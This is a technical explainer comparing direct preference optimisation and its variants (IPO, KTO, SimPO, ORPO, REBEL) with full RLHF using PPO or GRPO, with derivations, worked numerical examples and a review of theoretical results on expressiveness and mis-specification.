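# Direct preference optimisation against full RLHF: expressiveness, stability and scalability

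## How full RLHF works and what the simpler methods leave out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its responses. People, or another model standing in for them, mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses like the better one more probable. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, trace the standard procedure to Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work on human preferences and to InstructGPT, the instruction-following model that Ouyang and colleagues presented in 2022.

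Full RLHF first fits a separate scoring model to the recorded judgements. The language model then generates new responses, the scoring model rates them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards responses with higher scores. Since 2023 many developers have used a shorter procedure, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the judgements with one loss function, no separate scoring model and no new responses. IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO do much the same with other loss functions, and "direct methods" here refers to all five. Many of the disagreements about these methods arise from a particular line of the mathematics behind them.

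### Full RLHF, step by step

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response. Researchers call the model in training the policy, which is the reinforcement learning term for such a distribution over actions. They usually write it as $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where θ stands for the adjustable parameters.

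Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The loss is the negative log probability of each example:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Imitation teaches the format and register of good answers, but nothing in this loss penalises bad ones. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) showed this in *ORPO* by fine-tuning a small model, OPT-350M, on only the better response from each pair in a dialogue dataset. The log probability of the worse responses rose along with that of the better ones, even though the worse responses were not in the training data.

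In the textbook procedure for collecting preference pairs, the SFT model produces two responses to a prompt and a person picks one. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who wants help with a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline; the rejected one advises the student to just plead a busy week. By convention, $y_w$ is the chosen ("winning") response and $y_l$ is the rejected one.

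To turn such verdicts into scores, most of this work relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives every response a reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the chance of preferring one response to another a logistic function σ of the difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. This is a fairly strong assumption about people, because it puts all responses to a prompt on a single scale and so rules out circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). Raheja and Pochhi note that human judgements do contain them.

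The reward model is a network that outputs $r_\phi(x,y)$, often a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that produces a single number. Developers fit it by making the recorded verdicts as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The last stage trains the policy against these scores. Its objective is

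$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained policy's own responses, measures how far that policy has moved from the reference. β controls the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data, and that without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

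Ordinary gradient descent does not apply directly to this objective, because the average is over responses sampled from the policy itself, and sampling discrete tokens is not differentiable. Policy-gradient algorithms instead sample a response, score it, and raise or lower its log probability in proportion to its advantage, which is the score minus the expected score for that prompt.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the standard choice, estimates the expected score token by token with another learned network, the value network. It also limits the size of each step. Write ρ for the ratio between a token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that generated the response, and $A$ for the advantage. PPO then maximises

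$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

so that pushing the ratio more than ε in the favourable direction brings no further gain. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a newer algorithm, dispenses with the value network. The policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, and the advantage of a response is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Three responses with scores of 1, 0 and −1 would have advantages of about 1.22, 0 and −1.22. In both algorithms the policy then generates new responses, and the loop starts over.

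### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues called this pipeline "a complex and often unstable procedure". Their alternative builds on earlier work showing that the objective of the last stage can be solved exactly on paper. Lambert goes through the algebra line by line in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF.

Fix one prompt. The objective is to maximise the average of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the average of

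$$\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}$$

If the denominator were a probability distribution, this average would be a KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions agree. The denominator does not sum to 1. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)$, repairs that and changes the objective only by a constant, since $Z(x)$ does not depend on π. The best policy is therefore the normalised denominator:

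$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The formula multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward. The formula is of little practical use on its own because the partition function $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write.

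What Rafailov and colleagues did was to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The intractable term is still there. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels. Write $\ell_\pi(y)$ for the value of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at the response $y$. Then

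$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(y_1) - \beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(y_2)\big)$$

No reward model appears on the right-hand side. With the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$, and $\ell_\theta$ for its log ratio, maximum likelihood on the recorded verdicts yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,\ell_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

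This is the reward-model loss with the separate network's score replaced by the implicit reward, $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this quantity. Each training step raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$. The weight is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and small when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight.

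DPO removes the reward model, the value network and all generation during training. A reward model can score responses to prompts for which nobody has collected judgements, so PPO can train on those prompts, whereas DPO uses only the labelled pairs. PPO also evaluates the KL penalty on the policy's own responses throughout training. DPO has no separate KL term. The penalty's coefficient, β, becomes a factor inside the logistic function, and the loss directly involves the policy's probabilities only for responses in the dataset. The derivation of DPO also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses, which matters for the claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent.

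### A worked example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and let β = 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Reference probability × exp(reward) | 1.359 | 0.300 | 0.074 |
| Optimal policy | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 |
| Log of optimal over reference probability | 0.450 | −0.550 | −1.550 |

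The third row sums to Z = 1.733, and dividing by it gives the optimal policy. This policy makes A more likely than the reference policy does, but still gives the other answers some probability. Always answering A would give the full reward of 1 but incur a KL penalty of log 2 ≈ 0.69, for a net value of 0.31. That is hardly better than the reference policy's 0.30, while the optimal policy achieves 0.55. The probability of A depends heavily on β, rising to 0.92 at β = 0.5 and falling to 0.57 at β = 5.

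Each entry in the last row is the true reward minus log Z = 0.550. Because every entry has the same offset, the differences between entries equal the differences between rewards. For A and B the difference is 0.450 − (−0.550) = 1, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is σ(1) ≈ 0.73.

DPO works in the other direction. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and the predicted chance of preferring A to B is 0.5. Suppose the data contain many comparisons of A with B, of which 73% favour A. As A's implicit reward rises above B's, each pair that favours A gets less weight in the gradient and each pair that favours B gets more. When the margin reaches 1, these weights are 0.27 and 0.73. The two groups' contributions then cancel (0.73 × 0.27 on each side), and training settles with a predicted chance of 0.73, which matches the data.

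Training converges to the right ratio between A and B, which is all the A–B comparisons can determine. A policy with probabilities of 0.392 for A, 0.087 for B and 0.521 for C has the same margin between A and B, and so the same loss on those pairs, even though A is less likely than under the reference policy and C, the worst response, is now the most likely. Only comparisons that include C would rule this policy out. Lambert warns that in real training runs, too, the probability of the chosen responses can fall while their margin over the rejected ones grows. Researchers call this fall likelihood displacement.

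### What IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO change

The balance in the example depended on dissenting judges. If every recorded verdict favours A, nothing pulls back, and the DPO loss goes on falling as the margin goes to infinity. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that unanimity is common in finite data even where people really disagree, since a handful of labels on an 80–20 question may easily all fall on one side. Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic function with a squared distance from a finite target:

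$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

where τ plays the part of β. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and a unanimous preference, DPO drives the probability of the preferred response to 1 however large τ is. IPO stops at σ(1/2τ), which is 0.62 for τ = 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add that full RLHF partly escapes the problem by accident: reward models in practice fall short of the infinite rewards that unanimous data call for, and this underfitting keeps the policy near the reference. DPO loses that protection along with the reward model. Their own experiments are toy problems with a few actions and no language model, enough to exhibit the failure but not to say how often it bites.

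KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, does away with the pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train on single responses with a good or bad label, and borrow from prospect theory, the psychologists' account of how people weigh gains and losses, the idea that value depends on a reference point. With $\ell_\theta$ again for the log ratio, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\ell_\theta(y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \ell_\theta(y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

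The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ (with $\lambda_y$ standing for whichever applies) let a developer compensate for a shortage of good or bad examples. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between policy and reference. Raising the probability of good examples through a change that raises everything is therefore useless, because $z_0$ rises as well. Measuring $z_0$ properly would require fresh samples, so Ethayarajh and colleagues use a biased estimate that needs less computation. They match prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch and average the log ratios, with a floor at zero.

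SimPO removes the reference policy. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, observe that DPO rewards a response for its probability relative to the reference, while a model generating text uses only its own probabilities. They take as reward the average log probability per token, $m_\theta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,|y|$, multiplied by β, and require the chosen response to win by a margin γ:

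$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,m_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,m_\theta(y_l) - \gamma\big)\Big]$$

Dividing by the length $|y|$ matters because a response's total probability falls as it gets longer. The objective no longer has a KL penalty, explicit or implicit, so Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the policy from drifting too far from its starting point.

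ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimisation, merges preference training into SFT, so that it needs neither a reference policy nor a separate first stage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma\big(\log o_\theta(y_w) - \log o_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad o_\theta = \frac{P_\theta}{1-P_\theta}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, $o_\theta$ is the corresponding odds, and λ is small, between 0.1 and 0.25 in the larger models that Hong and colleagues trained. The second term adds the penalty on bad answers that they had found missing in their OPT-350M experiment.

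These methods differ in how closely they follow the RLHF objective. IPO still solves a KL-penalised problem, but replaces the Bradley–Terry reward with the probability of winning a comparison. KTO keeps the reference policy and a reward of the same form as DPO's. SimPO and ORPO are not derived from the RLHF objective, so a theorem relating DPO to that objective does not automatically apply to them.

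### Three choices that are often run together

"DPO against RLHF" sounds like a choice between two things. It bundles at least three.

One is whether the reward is explicit, a separate model that gives any response a score, or implicit in the policy's own probabilities.

The methods also differ in the data they use. Offline training uses a dataset fixed before training starts, while online training generates and labels new responses as it goes. Responses can also be on-policy, meaning they come from the current version of the policy, or off-policy, meaning they come from an older version or another model. Online training usually uses on-policy data and offline training usually uses off-policy data, but there are exceptions. For some of their experiments, Meng and colleagues had the starting model write five responses to each prompt, used a ranking model to pick the best and the worst, and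 then trained on the resulting fixed set. This training was offline, but its data began close to on-policy and became less so with every update. PPO is online but becomes slightly off-policy whenever it makes several updates on one batch of responses, and it uses the ratio ρ to correct for this.

The remaining choice is the loss: a pairwise one, which contrasts two responses, or a policy gradient, which weights each response by its advantage.

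Online DPO shows that these choices can be made separately. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a training loop in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter open model, generates several responses to a prompt and a reward model scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a preference pair for the ordinary DPO loss. For mathematics problems, a program that checks the final answer replaces the reward model, and each pair consists of one correct and one incorrect solution. The same loop can run GRPO on the same scores. Lanchantin and colleagues also varied $s$, the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Training is fully online at $s=1$ and offline if that model is never refreshed, and they tried intermediate values of 5, 10 and 100. When developers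 train in a few large rounds and generate a whole new dataset before each, they usually call the method iterative DPO.

PPO can also be run without its online part. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a clipped PPO loss on a fixed preference dataset, replacing the learned reward model with a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. This did as well as DPO on every model they tried except the largest, the 30-billion-parameter Llama.

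| Arrangement | Where the reward comes from | Responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RLHF with PPO or GRPO | Separate reward model | Fresh, from the policy | Policy gradient |
| DPO as first published | Implicit in the policy | Fixed dataset | Pairwise |
| Online DPO | Separate reward model or checker picks the pairs; implicit reward inside the loss | Fresh, from the policy | Pairwise |
| Offline PPO of Ethayarajh and colleagues | Fixed values of +1 and −1 | Fixed dataset | Policy gradient |

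Raheja and Pochhi's comparison of methods lists DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO as offline and PPO and GRPO as online. This matches the papers that introduced them, but it reflects how people first used these losses, not a property of the losses themselves. As a result, an experiment comparing PPO with ordinary DPO changes the reward, the data and the loss at once, and if one method wins, the result alone doesn't show which change was responsible.

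### Why DPO spread, and the terms of the comparison

The DPO paper came out in May 2023. According to Lambert, many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF with open-source code, and most models called "aligned" had only gone through SFT. DPO was appealing because its loss takes about four lines of code and training requires no generation. It took until about autumn for people to find data and settings that worked. Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, two open chat models from that autumn, then set off a wave of research on DPO and its variants that lasted through 2024. Lambert also gives some credit to UltraFeedback, a public dataset of judgements made by an AI model, because it spared researchers from collecting human ones.

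Rafailov and colleagues advertised DPO as "stable, performant, and computationally lightweight". We need to assess these claims separately, because evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

A method's expressiveness is the range of policies it could reach and patterns of human judgement it could fit if data were unlimited and training always found the optimum. For example, no method based on the Bradley–Terry formula can fit circular preferences.

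A stable training method gives similar results when the learning rate, β or the random seed changes slightly. It does not lower the probability of the chosen responses during training, and it does not quickly over-optimise, which happens when the policy keeps improving on the training signal while its true quality falls. A smooth loss curve is weak evidence of stability, since DPO's loss falls just as smoothly when unanimous labels are driving the policy to an extreme.

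Scalability is how well a method works as models, datasets and computing budgets grow. It includes the resources needed for each further gain, and whether the method can keep improving its responses with fresh data or stops once it has learned what it can from its original data.

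## Theory with unlimited data: which policies and judgements each method can express

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses, which no real network can do. Several theoretical papers therefore analyse which policy each method would reach if training always found the optimum, and how this depends on what the networks can represent.

### When both methods reach the same policy

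*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compares two sets of functions. The policy class, Π, contains every policy the language model could become under some setting of its parameters. The reward class, $\mathcal{R}$, contains every reward function the reward model could become. A policy also scores each response by its log probability, and $\mathcal{R}(\Pi)$ is the set of all such scoring functions.

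Their Theorem 2.2 assumes that $\mathcal{R} = \mathcal{R}(\Pi)$, so the reward model and the policy can express the same scores. It also assumes exact optimisation and leaves out the reference policy. The reinforcement learning stage replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which favours spreading probability over many responses. Under these assumptions, full RLHF and a direct method arrive at the same policy.

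The proof has two steps. Fitting a reward model and fitting the policy directly both maximise the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the same preference judgements over the same set of scoring functions, so they find the same function, $\hat r = \log\hat\pi$. The reinforcement learning stage then selects the policy closest in KL divergence to the distribution proportional to $\exp(\hat r)$. That distribution is $\hat\pi$, which belongs to the policy class, so this stage returns the same policy as the direct method.

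This argument holds for any number of pairs and whichever responses they include. When the data don't fully determine the policy or reward, both methods have many optima. In the earlier example with three responses, comparisons of A with B put no limit on the probability of C, and a reward model fitted to those comparisons could give C any score. The theorem guarantees that the two methods have the same set of optima, but two training runs may still reach different ones.

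Theorem 2.3 includes the reference policy again, which requires a further assumption. With β = 1, DPO's implicit reward is $\log\pi - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the policy that best fits the verdicts is $\hat\pi$ multiplied by the reference policy and renormalised. A limited network may be able to represent $\hat\pi$ but not this product. Swamy and colleagues assume that it can represent both, in which case DPO and full RLHF coincide again.

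Matching classes are a reasonable assumption, since the reward model is often a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer. There are well-known exceptions, such as InstructGPT, which used a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. Even with nearly matched networks, online training did better than offline training in Swamy and colleagues' own experiments, so the idealised result evidently leaves something out.

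### When a network is too weak

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, keep the assumptions of unlimited data and perfect optimisation but allow mis-specification, where the true reward or the best policy lies outside the model class. They assume that the pairs come from the reference policy and that the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model with a true reward $r^\star$. They grade a policy by its value, which is the RLHF objective with the true reward in place of the learned one.

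One of their constructions, with numbers filled in, illustrates most of the results. A prompt has two equally good responses, $a_1$ and $a_2$, with a reward of 1, and a bad one, $a_3$, with a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, and β is 0.1. If both networks can represent everything, full RLHF and DPO both reach the optimal policy, which splits almost all its probability between $a_1$ and $a_2$ and has a value of 0.96.

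Now suppose that the policy network is too weak because its structure forces the log probability of $a_3$ to lie halfway between those of $a_1$ and $a_2$. The policy can then suppress the bad response, $a_3$, only by also suppressing one of the good ones. Full RLHF does this. Its reward model is accurate, and in the reinforcement learning stage the policy learns to answer $a_1$ nearly every time. This gives a reward close to 1 and a KL penalty of about 0.11, for a net value of about 0.89.

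DPO stays at the uniform policy, with a value of 0.67. Its loss includes comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$, on which judges split evenly, so any difference between their probabilities makes the fit worse. The comparisons with $a_3$ do not offset this, because raising $a_1$ above $a_3$ pushes $a_2$ below $a_3$ by the same amount. DPO selects the policy that best predicts the verdicts, which for a limited network may not be the one with the highest value. Full RLHF with an exact reward model maximises the true value by construction, so in this case it can never do worse than DPO.

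The advantage shifts to DPO if the reward model has the restriction and the policy does not. A reward model that must give $a_3$ the average of its scores for $a_1$ and $a_2$ fits the verdicts best by scoring all three equally. The reinforcement learning stage then has no reward differences to optimise, so it returns the reference policy. DPO avoids this error because it has no separate reward model, and it recovers the optimum.

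| What the networks can represent | Value of full RLHF | Value of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Policy restricted | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Reward model restricted | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Both restricted in the same way | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Fresh data may not fully remedy DPO's failure with a weak policy. Shi and colleagues study online DPO with PILAF, a sampler that draws pairs from the current policy and gives extra weight to pairs whose implicit rewards differ widely. They prove that, with this sampler, the gradient of the online DPO loss approximates the gradient of the true value. The approximation gets worse as the rewards get larger, because the logistic function flattens. For example, judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model will choose the better response more than 99% of the time whether the reward difference is 5 or 12.

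Their counterexample has rewards of 12, 12 and 0 with β = 1, and caps the log ratio between $a_1$ and $a_2$ at 4. Calculating the gradients numerically, they find that offline and online DPO both settle on the uniform policy, which has a value of 8, whereas reinforcement learning reaches the cap and obtains about 9.9. However, online DPO does not always fail to close the gap. In the same calculation with the milder numbers used above (a reward of 1 and β = 0.1), any small imbalance between the two good responses grows, and online DPO ends up close to the policy that full RLHF finds.

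When both networks are too weak but their classes match, full RLHF and DPO again reach the same policy, for the reason Swamy and colleagues gave. Online DPO can beat both here. With rewards of 24, 12 and 0 and the same cap, it reaches a value of about 20.3, against 15.6 for the other two. Shi and colleagues trace this to the error that each method minimises. Improving a policy's true value amounts to reducing the squared error in reward differences on pairs of responses drawn from that policy. Ordinary reward modelling and offline DPO instead minimise an error on pairs from the reference policy. A perfect fit would bring both errors to zero, but when none exists, the policy's value depends a good deal on which responses the fit gets right.

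The setup of this comparison somewhat favours online DPO, however. In Shi and colleagues' analysis, the new pairs are labelled using the true preferences, which in practice would require human judges throughout training, while full RLHF gets a reward model fitted once, on old responses. Refitting that reward model on new judgements would give full RLHF the same information, and online DPO would lose its advantage if a fixed reward model labelled its pairs.

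If both networks are too weak and one is more expressive than the other, either method can perform better, and the more expressive network does not always help. In one construction, the reward class contains only one function, which wrongly ranks $a_1$ above $a_2$. Full RLHF still beats DPO, by 0.73 to 0.67, because the wrong ranking happens to push the policy away from the bad response. Such proofs show that a case exists but not how common it is.

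Shi and colleagues also tested the main cases on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, using an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. Full RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was weak, as the theory predicts. When both were weak, full RLHF did worse, which they attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two. The experiments used one small model and three random seeds. Freezing layers also changes how a network trains, not just what it can represent, so the results are encouraging but not a clean test of the theory.

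### Why a DPO policy must encode a value function

Which kind of mis-specification is more likely in practice? Both papers argue that it is the policy's, because a language model chooses one token at a time while the reward applies to the finished response. To choose the first token well, the policy has to reflect what is likely to follow it. Building on an earlier result of Rafailov and colleagues, Shi and colleagues write the optimal policy token by token as

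$$\pi^\star(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{q^\star(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. If $y_t$ ends the response, $q^\star$ is simply the reward. Otherwise it is a kind of average over the next token $s$:

$$q^\star(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{q^\star(s\mid x, y_{\le t})}{\beta}\Big)\Big]$$

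Reinforcement learning researchers call such a function a Q-function, a kind of value function. It measures how good it is to write a given token now, accounting for everything that could come after.

Suppose that β = 1 and a response can open in two ways. After the first opening, the reference policy produces an excellent ending (reward 2) 10% of the time and otherwise a worthless one (reward 0). The second opening always leads to a reward of 0.5. The formula gives the openings values of 0.49 and 0.50, so the optimal policy chooses between them in almost the same proportions as the reference policy. If the reference policy instead produced the excellent ending half the time, the value of the first opening would be 1.43, and the optimal policy's odds of choosing it would rise by a factor of about 2.6, even though the rewards are the same. A reward model only has to learn the three scores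 2, 0 and 0.5, while the optimal probabilities for the first token also depend on how often the reference policy produces each ending.

Swamy and colleagues make the same point about the correspondence between rewards and policies on which DPO rests. Converting a Q-function to a policy takes only an exponential and a normalisation, but converting a reward to either one requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. A method that fits the policy's token probabilities directly to the verdicts has to learn the solution to that problem from the data.

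Full RLHF still needs a capable policy, because its final product is also a language model that must encode the same values to be optimal. It has an advantage only when the policy cannot encode them, because it can then use a separate and perhaps accurate reward to choose among the policies the model can represent. Shi and colleagues add that when the true reward depends on only a few features, DPO's harder target can require many more samples.

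The argument also assumes that rewards are simpler than policies, which depends on the task. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a score that counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human-written one. A reward model would have to store the human summaries to compute this score for any prompt, and a policy that stored them too could copy them out.

### Is the equivalence conditional on the reference policy?

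Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, see a different and much more common failure. Write $\delta_\pi$ for $\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi(y_l\mid x)$, where $y_w$ is the response with the higher true reward. This log ratio is positive when the policy favours the better response. The formula for the optimal policy implies

$$\delta_{\pi^\star} = \delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

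with Δr for the difference in true reward. If the reference policy leans strongly enough towards the worse response, the optimal policy still leans that way. Yang and colleagues' central theorem holds that DPO and full RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}} > -\Delta r/\beta$ for every pair in the data.

A small example tests this. Let β = 1, let the reward difference be 0.5, and let the reference log ratio be −2, so that the condition fails. The optimum of full RLHF has a log ratio of −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. For DPO, the Bradley–Terry model implies that 62% of verdicts favour the better response. The DPO loss is lowest when the margin between the implicit rewards is 0.5, which also gives a log ratio of −1.5. If these are the only two responses, both methods raise the probability of the better one from 12% to 18%, so the response that most people reject is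 still the more likely one.

The "only if" half of the theorem fails. Yang and colleagues start from the RLHF optimum, raise the log ratio slightly and argue that the DPO loss falls, so the RLHF optimum cannot also be the DPO optimum. The loss they use here counts only verdicts for the better response. Raising the margin from 0.5 to 1 lowers the loss on those verdicts from 0.47 to 0.31. However, with the 38% of verdicts for the other response included, the loss rises from 0.66 to 0.69. The argument also never uses the theorem's condition, so it would apply equally to a pair that satisfies the condition, and would then contradict the "if" half.

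The appendices are also inconsistent on this point. One equation gives the same formula for DPO's optimum as for full RLHF's, while a remark elsewhere gives DPO's optimum as infinite. The optimum is infinite when all the recorded judgements on a pair agree, as they must if only one person has judged it. IPO addresses this problem, which arises whatever the reference policy's log ratio is and affects an unrestricted reward model just as much.

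The condition therefore identifies the pairs on which the KL-regularised objective, which both methods share, leaves the worse response ahead, so it does not separate the two methods. This is consistent with Theorem 2.3 of Swamy and colleagues, which requires certain policies to be representable but places no condition on which response the reference policy favours. Yang and colleagues accept in an appendix that full RLHF also prefers the rejected response in these cases, though they regard this as a legitimate trade-off for full RLHF and a hidden fault in DPO. The "undesirable solution space" in which they say DPO can get stuck consists of policies whose log ratio lies between the reference policy's and zero. In the example, the RLHF optimum also lies in this space. The same remedies work for both methods. Here, either a β below 0.25 or a better reference policy would be enough.

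The paper raises a real problem with the shared objective, but its estimate of the problem's size is hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1. The reference log ratios had a standard deviation of about 47, whereas Δr/β averaged only 0.20, so whether a pair passed depended almost entirely on which response was more probable under the reference policy. Since total probability falls with length, a good response can easily fail the test because it is longer. An average Δr/β of 0.20 also implies an average reward difference of 0.02. On the Bradley–Terry scale, judges would split almost evenly at that difference, which suggests that the scores were on some other scale and that the true violation rate is lower.

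Their proposed method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a margin to the DPO loss that is larger for responses the reference policy finds improbable. In one experiment, they made the reference policy worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% of the data. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's, CPO then had a length-adjusted win rate of 27.6%, against 17.2% for DPO. This is decent evidence that a bad reference policy holds DPO back. The experiment did not include full RLHF, so it doesn't show whether full RLHF would avoid the same problem.

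### What a preference pair leaves out

The results so far concern what a network can learn from the verdicts, but the format of the verdicts also limits expressiveness. Each pair records which response won, but not how much better it was. With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry model recovers a reward difference from the proportion of judges who agree, giving 4.6 if 99% prefer one response and 0.41 if 60% do. But that proportion doesn't measure how important the difference is. Nearly everyone will notice a garbled sentence, while only a minority may notice a wrong drug dose. A reward fitted to pairs will then treat the garbled sentence as the greater fault, and so will a DPO policy.

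Full RLHF has this weakness only when its reward model learns from pairs. The reinforcement learning stage can use any number as a reward, including a rating on a scale, a weighted sum of several scores or the output of a program. DPO as first published can learn only from pairs.

Converting a program's pass or fail result into preference pairs loses information. Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0, and the reference policy passes 20% of the time. With β = 1, the optimal policy passes about 40% of the time and keeps the reference policy's proportions among passing responses. In pairs of one pass and one fail, the pass always wins, so fitting them exactly requires an infinite margin, and the pairs don't indicate where to stop. They also don't compare passing responses with each other, so a policy can fit them perfectly while concentrating on a single passing response. If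 all the sampled responses to a prompt pass, or all fail, there is no pair to train on.

Several direct methods replace the verdict with a number. REBEL, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, regresses the difference in implicit rewards on the difference in actual rewards:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REBEL}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_1)-\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_2) - \big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

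The partition function cancels as it does in DPO, but the target is now finite and reflects how strong the preference is. Two passing responses have a target of 0, which leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. REBEL works in rounds and measures the log ratio $\ell_\theta$ against the policy from the start of the current round.

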